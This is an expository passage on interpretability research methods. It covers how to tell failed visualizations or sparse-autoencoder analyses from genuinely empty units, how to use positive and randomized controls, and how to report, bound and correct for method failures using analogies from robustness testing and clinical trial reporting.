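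A much larger survey covered nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. More than 90% of them did not work the way scientists had thought, according to the Allen Institute's *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds* (2019).

The survey is strong evidence that a model of selected neurons can describe the whole population poorly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Much of the classic work used cats and monkeys, while the survey used mice. Buice, a researcher at the Allen Institute, acknowledges in Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* that mouse vision may be very different from ours. Some of the difference between the classic findings and the survey's could therefore be due to species.

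## How can a failed method be told from a unit with nothing to find?

A blank image doesn't show whether the search failed, the unit is dead, or the unit has no preferred pattern. But unlike someone recording from a mouse's brain, researchers who study artificial networks can try any input, replay the search step by step, and run the same method on networks for which they already know the answer.

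### Comparing the result with real inputs

The quickest check is to run the network on real data and see whether the unit activates. If it does, it isn't dead, even if the search found nothing. If it stays inactive on n independent examples, it probably activates on fewer than 3/n of such inputs, because a unit that activated at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of staying inactive on all n ((1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). With 10,000 photographs, the limit is about 1 in 3,300. The unit may still respond to something rarer, or to something missing from the collection.

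Sometimes a researcher can prove that a unit is dead on every possible input. If x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the sum in ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4) is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2, so the neuron never activates. The same reasoning works through several layers, but the bounds get looser with each one, so this kind of proof is less likely to succeed in a deep network.

If the unit does activate on real data, the next step is to compare the optimized image with the best real one. If the best photograph gives an activation of 8 and the optimized image gives 5, the search has missed the maximum. If the optimized image gives 12, the search has succeeded in going beyond the natural range, but there may still be a higher maximum, and the image may not explain what the unit does on photographs. For example, the feather unit that Geirhos and colleagues altered could pass this check with a picture of a donut.

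The best photograph can also help distinguish a failed search from an excessive penalty. Suppose the search maximizes a(x) − R(x) and returns a gray square that doesn't activate the unit. The penalty R(x) is 3 for the photograph and 0 for the square. The photograph scores 8 − 3 = 5 and the square scores 0, so the search missed a better answer. If the penalty were four times as strong, the photograph would score 8 − 12 = −4 and the square would beat it. In that case, the researcher should try a weaker penalty before concluding that the search failed.

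### Warning signs from robustness testing

Researchers who test the robustness of image classifiers have a similar problem. They use a gradient search, called an attack, to look for a small change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If the search misses a change that exists, the classifier looks more robust than it is, just as a unit can look empty after a failed visualization.

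Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-evaluated seven published defenses, most of which had received flawed evaluations. They used 100 images for each and repaired the attacks. The results for four of the defenses were:

| Defense | Problems with the attack | Original robust accuracy | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradient | 95% | 1% |
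| k-Winners-Take-All | Noisy gradient, best image not returned | 67% | 9% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Very small gradients, too few steps | 77% | 1% |

An attack can also fail because the classifier is robust. A classifier trained to resist attacks had a robust accuracy of 48%, the same as the original figure for ensemble diversity, but the 100-step attack on it showed no warning signs. Robust accuracy alone was therefore not enough to tell a robust classifier from a poor search.

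Pintor and colleagues propose six warning signs, each of which has a rough counterpart in activation maximization:

| Warning sign in an attack | Counterpart for a unit | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | The image never changes | Maximize the sum before the ReLU, or alter the backward pass |
| Tiny changes to the image make the loss jump | The activation jumps between steps | Average the gradient over slightly altered copies |
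| The attack succeeds but returns a later, failed image | An earlier image had a higher activation | Keep the best image |
| The loss is still falling at the end | The activation is still rising | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The activation is high only in an altered network | Measure and optimize in the original network |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | The search can't match the best photograph even without a penalty | Change the objective or the starting image |

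The researcher checks the first two signs on a sample of ten images before running the full attack, because the remaining steps are pointless if the gradient is useless. After the attack, the researcher checks the next three signs, and then the last one if the attack still fails for no apparent reason. The fourth sign is present when the improvement over the last ten steps is at least 1% of the total range. For example, if a unit's activation rises from 0 to 10 over a run and 0.4 of that rise comes in the last ten steps, the gain is 4% and the search needs more time.

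The third sign revealed a bug in four widely used libraries. Their implementations of a standard attack returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A visualization program that returns its last image can also discard an earlier success.

The sixth sign is especially informative for attacks because success is always possible when the change has no limit, since the search could turn the image into a picture of something else. A photograph that activates the unit similarly shows that a search for an activating input can succeed. If no real input activates the unit, success may be impossible, and a failed search is harder to interpret.

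Pintor and colleagues also ran two standard attacks on six newer defenses, which kept 47% to 90% robust accuracy. All six triggered the last warning sign on some images, so those figures may be too high. The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. The experiments also tested attacks rather than visualizations, so they don't measure what share of failed visualizations these signs would catch.

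### Repeating the search in other ways

If five restarts give activations of 0, 0, 9, 0 and 11, the blank images came from bad starting points. If every restart fails, the strength of the evidence that the unit has nothing to find depends on the number of restarts. A search that succeeds from 20% of starting points has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵), and the chance of failing every time doesn't fall below 5% until there are 14 restarts. Restarts can also converge on the same poor local maximum, as in Linse and colleagues' toy function.

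Another option is to start the search from the photograph that activates the unit most. The unit is already active there, so its own ReLU lets the gradient through. If the activation rises, say from 8 to 14, the earlier search probably failed because it started from noise. But the new image will keep some of the photograph's content, so a dog in it may be left over from the photograph rather than something that activates the unit. If the activation doesn't rise, the photograph may already be near a local maximum, or something else may be blocking the search.

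Changing the backward pass tests a more specific explanation, that inactive ReLUs were holding the search back. They probably were if a leaky or redirected gradient produces an image with a much higher activation in the unaltered network. If it doesn't, that rules out little, because the search may have failed for another reason. A recognizable picture isn't enough to count as success, as the animal faces in the "poncho" image show.

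A second method is most useful if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. Two gradient searches can both fail at the same inactive ReLU, but a researcher doesn't need a gradient to find the 50 photographs that activate the unit most. If most of them show a dog's snout, and covering the snout removes the activation, then a search that returned a blank image failed. If the photographs have nothing obvious in common, the unit may not respond to any single pattern, or it may respond to something that people don't notice.

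For attribution, the second method can directly test the parts that a map highlights. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, replace part of an input with plausible content and test whether the output changes more than expected by chance. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME selected only the one on the left. Replacing that animal lowered the network's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the other lowered it to 0.307. They also warn that picking the parts with the largest measured effects tends to overstate those effects, which is a reason to measure them again on new data. The completeness check and the AtP* bound also safeguard attribution.

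### Positive controls

None of these checks measures how often a method misses something that is there. Researchers can measure this only with positive controls, which are cases with a known answer. For example, the tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. Because the program determines the weights, researchers know which parts of the network carry out the task, known as its circuit.

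Unlike trained networks, Tracr's have mostly zero weights and don't pack several features into the same neurons. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits. During training, they ran a network on one input but replaced some of its activations with those from another. Replacing a part of the circuit had to change the output exactly as replacing the matching step of the program would, and replacing a part outside the circuit had to leave the output unchanged. On one task, they compared the weights of the new network and of Tracr's with those of an ordinary trained transformer, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. The new network scored 0.16 and Tracr's scored 6.87.

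Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by replacing activations, did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. A randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier tests on circuits worked out by hand had shown little difference between the two methods. ACDC beat attribution patching 91% of the time, but it was not significantly better than a version of attribution patching that uses integrated gradients.

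Some gradient-based methods may have done poorly partly because of the controls. The gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they made no errors on the validation data. They argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in such small networks won't be reliable in large language models. That argument is less convincing for gradient-based methods if ordinary networks have larger gradients. A method that works on these networks may also fail on a language model, because each network does one small task, while a language model does many at once.

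The known answers are also less certain than they sound. In one network, Gupta and colleagues found that setting a part outside the circuit to zero changed every output, although replacing the parts outside the circuit with activations from other inputs had almost no effect. In addition, researchers can use only the controls they manage to build. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 networks to the collection but dropped 21 because the trained network didn't reproduce its program and one because the program took too long to compile, which left eight. If programs that are hard to train also have circuits that are hard to find, the remaining controls will make methods look better than they are.

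Researchers can test sparse autoencoders by planting features in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides such data, with 16,384 known directions in its main model. To measure recovery, it pairs each latent with at most one planted direction and averages the pairs' cosine similarities. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this model to check whether common quality scores rise with true recovery. It also measures whether each latent activates at the same times as its planted feature, since a latent can have the right direction but activate on the wrong inputs.

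Planted features reveal failures that the usual measure of quality misses. That measure is explained variance:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

In experiments with planted features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. This can happen if, for example, the planted directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the autoencoder learns (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Adding 0.71 times the first two latents gives (1, 0), and adding 0.71 times the first and third gives (0, 1). The reconstruction is perfect, but no latent has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with either planted direction.

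The detection rate determines how strongly a blank result suggests that a unit has no clear pattern. Suppose half the units in a network have a clear pattern, and the method always returns a blank for the other half. If it detects 90% of the clear patterns, a blank unit has a 9% chance of having one that the method missed (0.05/0.55). With a detection rate of 50%, the chance is 33%. With 8%, roughly the rate for those three designs, it is 48%, so a blank result would be almost no evidence that the unit lacks a pattern. These figures apply to a real network only if its patterns are about as easy to detect as those in the controls.

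### Randomized controls

Positive controls show what a method misses. Randomized controls show what results it produces when a network has learned nothing, as with the random BERT from the first section, on which a sentiment probe still worked. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomize the labels instead of the network.

In an appendix, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researchers run the same method on the trained network and on copies with random weights, then calculate

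p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. The researchers used 20 random copies of BERT and tested probes on every layer. With 1,000 sentences, sentiment probes on the trained network did much better than guessing in every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies in any layer, though their lead over the random copies tended to grow in later layers.

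The test doesn't reject every result. When probes predicted parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network still did better than the random copies, though the effect sizes were "substantially reduced" from those measured against a baseline that always predicts the most common label. If that baseline scored 50%, for example, the random copies 70% and the trained network 90%, the lead would shrink from 40 points to 20. In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from their names, and the final layers of a trained language model beat copies that kept its word embeddings but had random weights elsewhere.

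The sentiment result may partly reflect the small number of random copies. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one copy matches the trained network, p rises to 0.095 and the layer fails at the usual 5% threshold. Testing all 12 layers also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 12, and a layer would then need at least 239 random copies to pass. A nonsignificant result here leaves open whether BERT learned anything about sentiment.

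Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each of 100 latents per autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of the latent from texts that activated it. The language model then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of texts fitted the explanation.

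For the largest model, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped. The scoring could still detect a complete lack of structure, since scores fell close to chance when the researchers fed the trained network random noise in place of each token's embedding. In the smallest models, trained networks had a clearer advantage, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separate trained and random one-layer networks.

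The examples suggest why random networks did so well. One latent from an untrained network activated on the word "trainers", and others activated on "papers" or "Fest". Random weights don't erase the identity of a word, so an autoencoder can find latents for single words that are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy:

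H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token i. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it tended to stay lower. Some latents from trained networks combined high entropy with a good explanation score, which suggests a concept broader than a single word.

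Heap and colleagues show that a high average explanation score is not enough to establish that a network learned the features in question. They stress that their results don't show that sparse autoencoders fail on trained networks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a related problem with randomness in the autoencoder rather than the language model. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and editing the model's behavior.

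If the same search produces equally clear pictures in a network with random weights, the clear pictures from the trained network are not evidence of learning. This randomized control can't be used to determine why a single image is blank.

### Checking the scores

A latent can have a clear explanation and still fail to activate on many of the inputs the explanation covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this on a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. This test doesn't use an explanation, so a bad explanation can't cause a low score.

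Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. The new texts might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare samples with the originals without knowing where each came from. People rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it. They rated all 16 texts written for unrelated latents as weakly related or unrelated. The latents themselves therefore seem to have low sensitivity.

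This matters when a researcher tests whether a latent is dead by writing texts that should activate it. If the latent's sensitivity is 20%, there is a 33% chance that none of five good texts will activate it. The problem may be more common than these figures suggest, because the study kept only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents it sampled. It excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the text.

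Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different problem with the test that uses marked tokens. In the version behind stored results on Neuronpedia, the number of marks reveals many of the answers. In texts that activate a latent, the program marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's highest activation. In the other texts, it marks as many tokens as have any activation in an average activating text. For example, if activating texts typically have four active tokens, but only two reach the 30% threshold, they get two marks and the other texts get four.

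Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and ignores the explanation. Across 1,001 stored runs for 500 latents from GPT-2 small, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of text. The rule had an advantage because Chen gave it the number of marks in the nonactivating texts. A version without that information scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, still above the language models' 0.844.

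The language models may not have taken the shortcut. Chen removed the clue by giving both kinds of text the same pattern of marks, then reran one of the language models. The counting rule fell to chance, but the model's score changed by only 0.001. Heap and colleagues' scorer also seems not to have depended on such clues, since it scored close to chance in their noise experiment.

Chen also checked whether a scorer can use the explanation when the text contains fewer clues. On new passages cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev predicted how strongly each token would activate each of 49 latents. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right explanation, and 0.013 when Chen swapped in an explanation from another latent. Chen recommends reporting a method's score alongside the best score a rule can get without the explanation.

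It is unclear whether the clues have changed any published ranking of latents. Chen compared Jev's rankings on the stored texts with those on the new passages, and this test did not show that the clues had distorted the order. But when Chen planted a clue in the data for half of 43 latents, the same test failed to detect it in all 200 trials.

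## How should failures be reported and corrected for?

Interpretability has no enforced rules for reporting failed runs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that papers may leave out negative results, failure cases and coverage statistics. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines, such as evaluating random or complete samples and reporting the negative cases.

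Statisticians have a similar problem with simulation studies, which test statistical methods on artificial data. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 482 of them. Only 23% mentioned failed runs, 19% reported how common they were, and 14% explained how the researchers had handled them. Some of the other studies may have had no failures, but readers can't tell, so the paper recommends stating explicitly when no runs failed.

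Poor handling of failures can have lasting effects. A 1996 simulation study supported the rule, popular in medical research, that logistic regression needs at least ten cases of the outcome for each variable. The rule has more than 8,000 citations, but later research found that the study's results depended on how it had handled runs that failed to converge.

### What should a study count?

A minimum report follows the units from the full network to the final result. For network A from the earlier example, with invented failure types, it might look like this:

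| Stage | Units |
|---|---|
| In the network | 1,000 |
| Sampled | 1,000 |
| Excluded before the search | 0 |
| Attempted | 1,000 |
| Failed: program crashed | 60 |
| Failed: blank image | 200 |
| Failed: activation below the best photograph | 80 |
| Retained | 660 |
| Specialized among the retained units | 360 |

In most studies the first few numbers would differ, because researchers sample a small part of the network or drop rarely active latents before they start. Dead units need their own row, because finding one is a result and shouldn't be counted as a failed search.

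Researchers should also fix the retention rule before they see the results. In the sample plan in *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022), researchers exclude runs that don't converge, don't replace them, and report their proportion for each method. If more than 10% of runs fail in some setting, they may change the settings but must disclose the change. A rule for visualization might retain a unit if at least one of ten restarts activates it more than the best photograph does. *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies* (Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests a pilot study before registering such a plan, because some failures are hard to foresee.

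Medical researchers have used this kind of accounting for decades. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 30-item checklist for reporting randomized trials and a diagram that tracks participants from enrollment to analysis. New items cover who is included in each analysis and how the researchers handled missing data. One reason for the diagram, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, is that participants excluded after assignment to a treatment are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

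The CONSORT checklist may have improved reporting. A review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, found that journals endorsing the checklist had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the checklist was the cause.

Trials also have a standard way to handle people who don't follow the plan. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every participant in the group they were assigned to, even if they stopped the treatment. Researchers studying a network could similarly keep every attempted unit in the total. But a patient who stops taking a drug can still have their blood pressure measured, while a failed search leaves no measurement. Researchers could fill in a value, such as "not specialized", but *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for trial protocols, warns that filling in missing outcomes avoids bias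 only under strong assumptions.

The label "intention to treat" isn't enough either. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* found that 22% of trials with that label in four leading journals in 2008 had excluded participants who didn't receive their assigned treatment. An earlier review found 13% for 1999, though the increase could be due to chance. So a paper that claims to cover "all units" should still give the counts.

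### A benchmark that listed its failures

The 2026 benchmark of survival models, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, is an example of such reporting. Its 1,470 planned experiments covered 10 methods, 49 datasets and 3 criteria for choosing each method's settings. A combination of method and dataset counted as a failure if any of its five rounds of testing produced no result. Under this strict rule, 48, 50 or 56 of the 490 combinations failed, depending on the criterion, for a total of 154 failures, or about 10% of the experiments.

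An appendix lists the failures by cause. Two methods, SurvTRACE and CoxTime, accounted for all 15 memory failures, and only an unregularized Cox regression had numerical errors. Other runs exceeded the 15-hour time limit. The main analysis used every successful run. When the researchers repeated it on only the datasets where all ten methods had finished, the main findings did not change, so the failures are less likely to have distorted them, at least for datasets that every method could handle.

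Comparing methods only on runs where all of them worked can change the result. Pawel and colleagues reanalyzed a simulation study of seven methods for combining the results of published research. In one setting with no real effect, a standard method that never failed reported a false effect in about 2% of runs, which made it look too cautious against the 5% target. In the 21% of runs where all seven methods worked, its false-positive rate was about 7%, which made it look too lenient. The rate was higher because two of the other methods need statistically significant results as input and failed on runs with too few of them. Dropping those runs left a set with more misleading data.

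### Could the result have been different?

If a researcher predicts that most units in a layer are specialized, then treats every unit without a clear image as a failed search, no result could count against the prediction. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too much on intuition and should test hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. To do this, researchers have to separate properties of the method from properties of the network.

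Leavitt and Morcos show how to turn a vague claim into a strong hypothesis. The claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. Researchers can test whether such neurons exist, but finding them is little evidence of whether the network needs them. A stronger hypothesis predicts that deleting neurons that respond to curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that deleting more selective neurons will lower it further. The strongest version includes a competing prediction that removing a combination of neurons will do more damage than removing single ones.

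A testable claim about specialization would similarly include a rule for counting failures. If the prediction is that at least half of network A's units are specialized, 360 specialized units and 340 failures neither confirm nor refute it. If the prediction is at least 75%, the same data refute it, because counting every failure as specialized would bring the total to only 700, which is still too few.

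The definition of failure also needs care. Leavitt and Morcos describe an example from Huszár in which a neuron responds to random noise. Its optimal image may be a gray square, although the images it responds to in practice look like static. A rule that counts every gray square as a failed search would misclassify a successful search for this neuron.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), experiments that intervene on a network come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard but still lack stable units and clear criteria for success or failure.

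### Worst-case bounds

Researchers can calculate the range of possible results without assuming anything about why units failed. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this approach to work by Manski in 1989. If F is the unknown number of specialized units among network A's failures, the true share is

(360 + F) / 1,000

F can be anything from 0 to 340, which gives the earlier range of 36% to 70%. Its width, 34 percentage points, equals the share of units that failed.

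For network B, which had 360 specialized units among 870 retained, the range is 36% to 49%. The two ranges overlap, so the data are not enough to determine which network is more specialized, even though the specialized shares of retained units differ by 13 points.

The main drawback of worst-case bounds is that they can be wide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that Cochran tried them for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. They also don't work for the average of a quantity with no limits. If an activation can be arbitrarily high, a single failed unit could raise the average by any amount. The median is safer. If 340 of 1,000 values are missing, the median must lie between about the 160th and the 500th lowest of the 660 known values.

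Assumptions can narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each one contributes, so that readers can decide which to accept. For network A, each of these assumptions on its own gives:

| Assumption about the failures | Share of specialized units |
|---|---|
| None | 36% to 70% |
| The 60 crashes were random | 38% to 68% |
| Failed units are no more likely to be specialized than retained ones | 36% to 54.5% |
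| Failed units are exactly as likely to be specialized as retained ones | 54.5% |

If the crashes were random, the other 940 units should represent the network, and between 360 and 640 of them are specialized. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied the same idea to a study of HIV in Malawi. Some test results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved away, and treating these cases as unrelated to HIV status narrowed the bounds. This is a good reason to report failures by type instead of as a single total.

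The last assumption gives a single number, but that number is wrong because 40% of network A's units are specialized. Researchers who drop failures make this assumption without stating it. Unstated assumptions may be common in the field. *Position* (2026) examined groups of 10 and 30 papers for the assumptions behind their causal claims and found no sections devoted to those assumptions, although the audit of 30 papers relied on abstracts and metadata.

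Bounds make sense only if each failed unit has a true value. Wünsch and colleagues argue that a failed run in a comparison of methods usually has none, because the failure is the result. A unit can be specialized whether or not a search succeeds, so if a study measures specialization, a failed unit still has a true value, which is missing from the data. But if the study rates how clear the visualizations are, a failed unit has no value because there is no visualization to rate.

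For comparisons aimed at users, Wünsch and colleagues recommend testing what people would do after a failure, which might be to look at the photographs that activate the unit most. If 80 visualizations average 0.7 out of 1 and photographs for the other 20 units average 0.6, the combined procedure scores 0.68. That score covers every unit, but it no longer measures visualization alone.

### Weighting by the chance of success

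If some kinds of units fail more often than others, researchers can correct for this by weighting each retained unit by 1 divided by its estimated chance of success. In the earlier example with two layers, the search worked on 90% of units in the early layer and 50% in the late layer. An early unit therefore gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and a late unit gets a weight of 2, because it also stands in for one that failed.

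The retained units included 90 specialized ones in the early layer and 150 in the late layer. The weighted number of specialized units is 90/0.9 + 150/0.5 = 400, and the weights of all 700 retained units add up to 1,000. The estimate is therefore 400/1,000, or 40%, which is correct.

This works only if success is unrelated to specialization within each layer. In network A, all the units are in one layer and look alike on every recorded trait, so the researcher can only use the overall success rate of 66%. Every retained unit then gets the same weight, so the estimate stays at 54.5%. The correct weights would be 1/0.9 for specialized units and 1/0.5 for the rest, giving 360/0.9 = 400 specialized units and 300/0.5 = 600 others. But the researcher can't calculate those success rates without knowing how many of the failed units are specialized.

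Weighting also requires retained units of every kind, preferably more than a few. If the method succeeds on only 1% of one kind, each success counts as 100 units, so a few unusual successes can dominate the estimate.

### Following up a sample of failures

For data where missingness may depend on the missing value itself, *Causal Quantile Treatment Effects with missing data by double-sampling* (2023) proposes going back to some of the missing cases and collecting the data in another way. In medicine, this could mean telephone interviews or a manual review of patients' charts, as *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) explains.

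For network A, the researcher could choose 50 of the 340 failures at random and examine them with a second method. Suppose 6 of the 50 (12%) turn out to be specialized. That suggests 0.12 × 340 = 40.8 specialized units among all the failures, so the estimate for the network is

(360 + 40.8) / 1,000 = 40.1%

The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × 0.34 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50) = 0.031

or 3 percentage points. Examining 50 units therefore reduces a range of 34 points to one of about 6, without any assumption about why the search failed.

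The estimate depends on the second method. If it fails on 10 of the 50 units, and 6 of the other 40 are specialized, the share among the 50 could be from 12% to 32%. The estimate for the network then ranges from 40.1% to 46.9%, before allowing for sampling error. The second method may also classify units as specialized more or less readily than the first. Running it on some of the retained units would show whether the two methods agree.

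### Is it too expensive to audit failures?

A sample of failures may be enough when a researcher has millions of latents and can't examine every failure. The margin of error depends on the number of failures examined and the share of units that failed, and hardly at all on the size of the network. If 34% of 16 million latents failed and the follow-up again found 6 specialized latents among 50 failures, the follow-up would still contribute about 3 percentage points to the margin. Examining 100 failures would reduce that to about 2.

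Survey agencies face the same decision when people don't respond. *Stop or Continue Data Collection* (2015) simulates follow-up samples of different sizes to see how much accuracy each would give an agency that can't afford to contact everyone. *A note on the optimum allocation of resources* (2023) argues for spending a fixed budget in the way that minimizes the estimate's error, whereas agencies often try to get answers from as many nonrespondents as possible.

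Recovering only the easiest failures can also make an estimate for a whole network less accurate. Suppose a researcher reruns the search on network A's easiest failures and rescues 50 units, 30 of them specialized. The share of units retained rises from 66% to 71%, but the share of specialized units among them rises from 54.5% to 54.9%, further from the true 40%. A random sample of 50 failures would have been more useful, even if each unit took longer to examine.

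A small sample is much less useful for ruling out something rare. If none of 50 sampled failures has a certain property, up to about 6% of all failures could have it. That is around 20 units in network A, or more than 300,000 in the dictionary of 16 million. A researcher looking for a rare but dangerous latent would need a much larger sample or a targeted search.

Wünsch and colleagues suggest that researchers with no time for any follow-up report the results for cases where every method worked, the results for each method's own successes, and the failure rates. This takes little work, because the program that runs the searches can record the failures automatically, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare on all cases.

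Lan and colleagues also want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, and they warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Researchers could fill in every row of the table for network A and still count a misleading image as a success.
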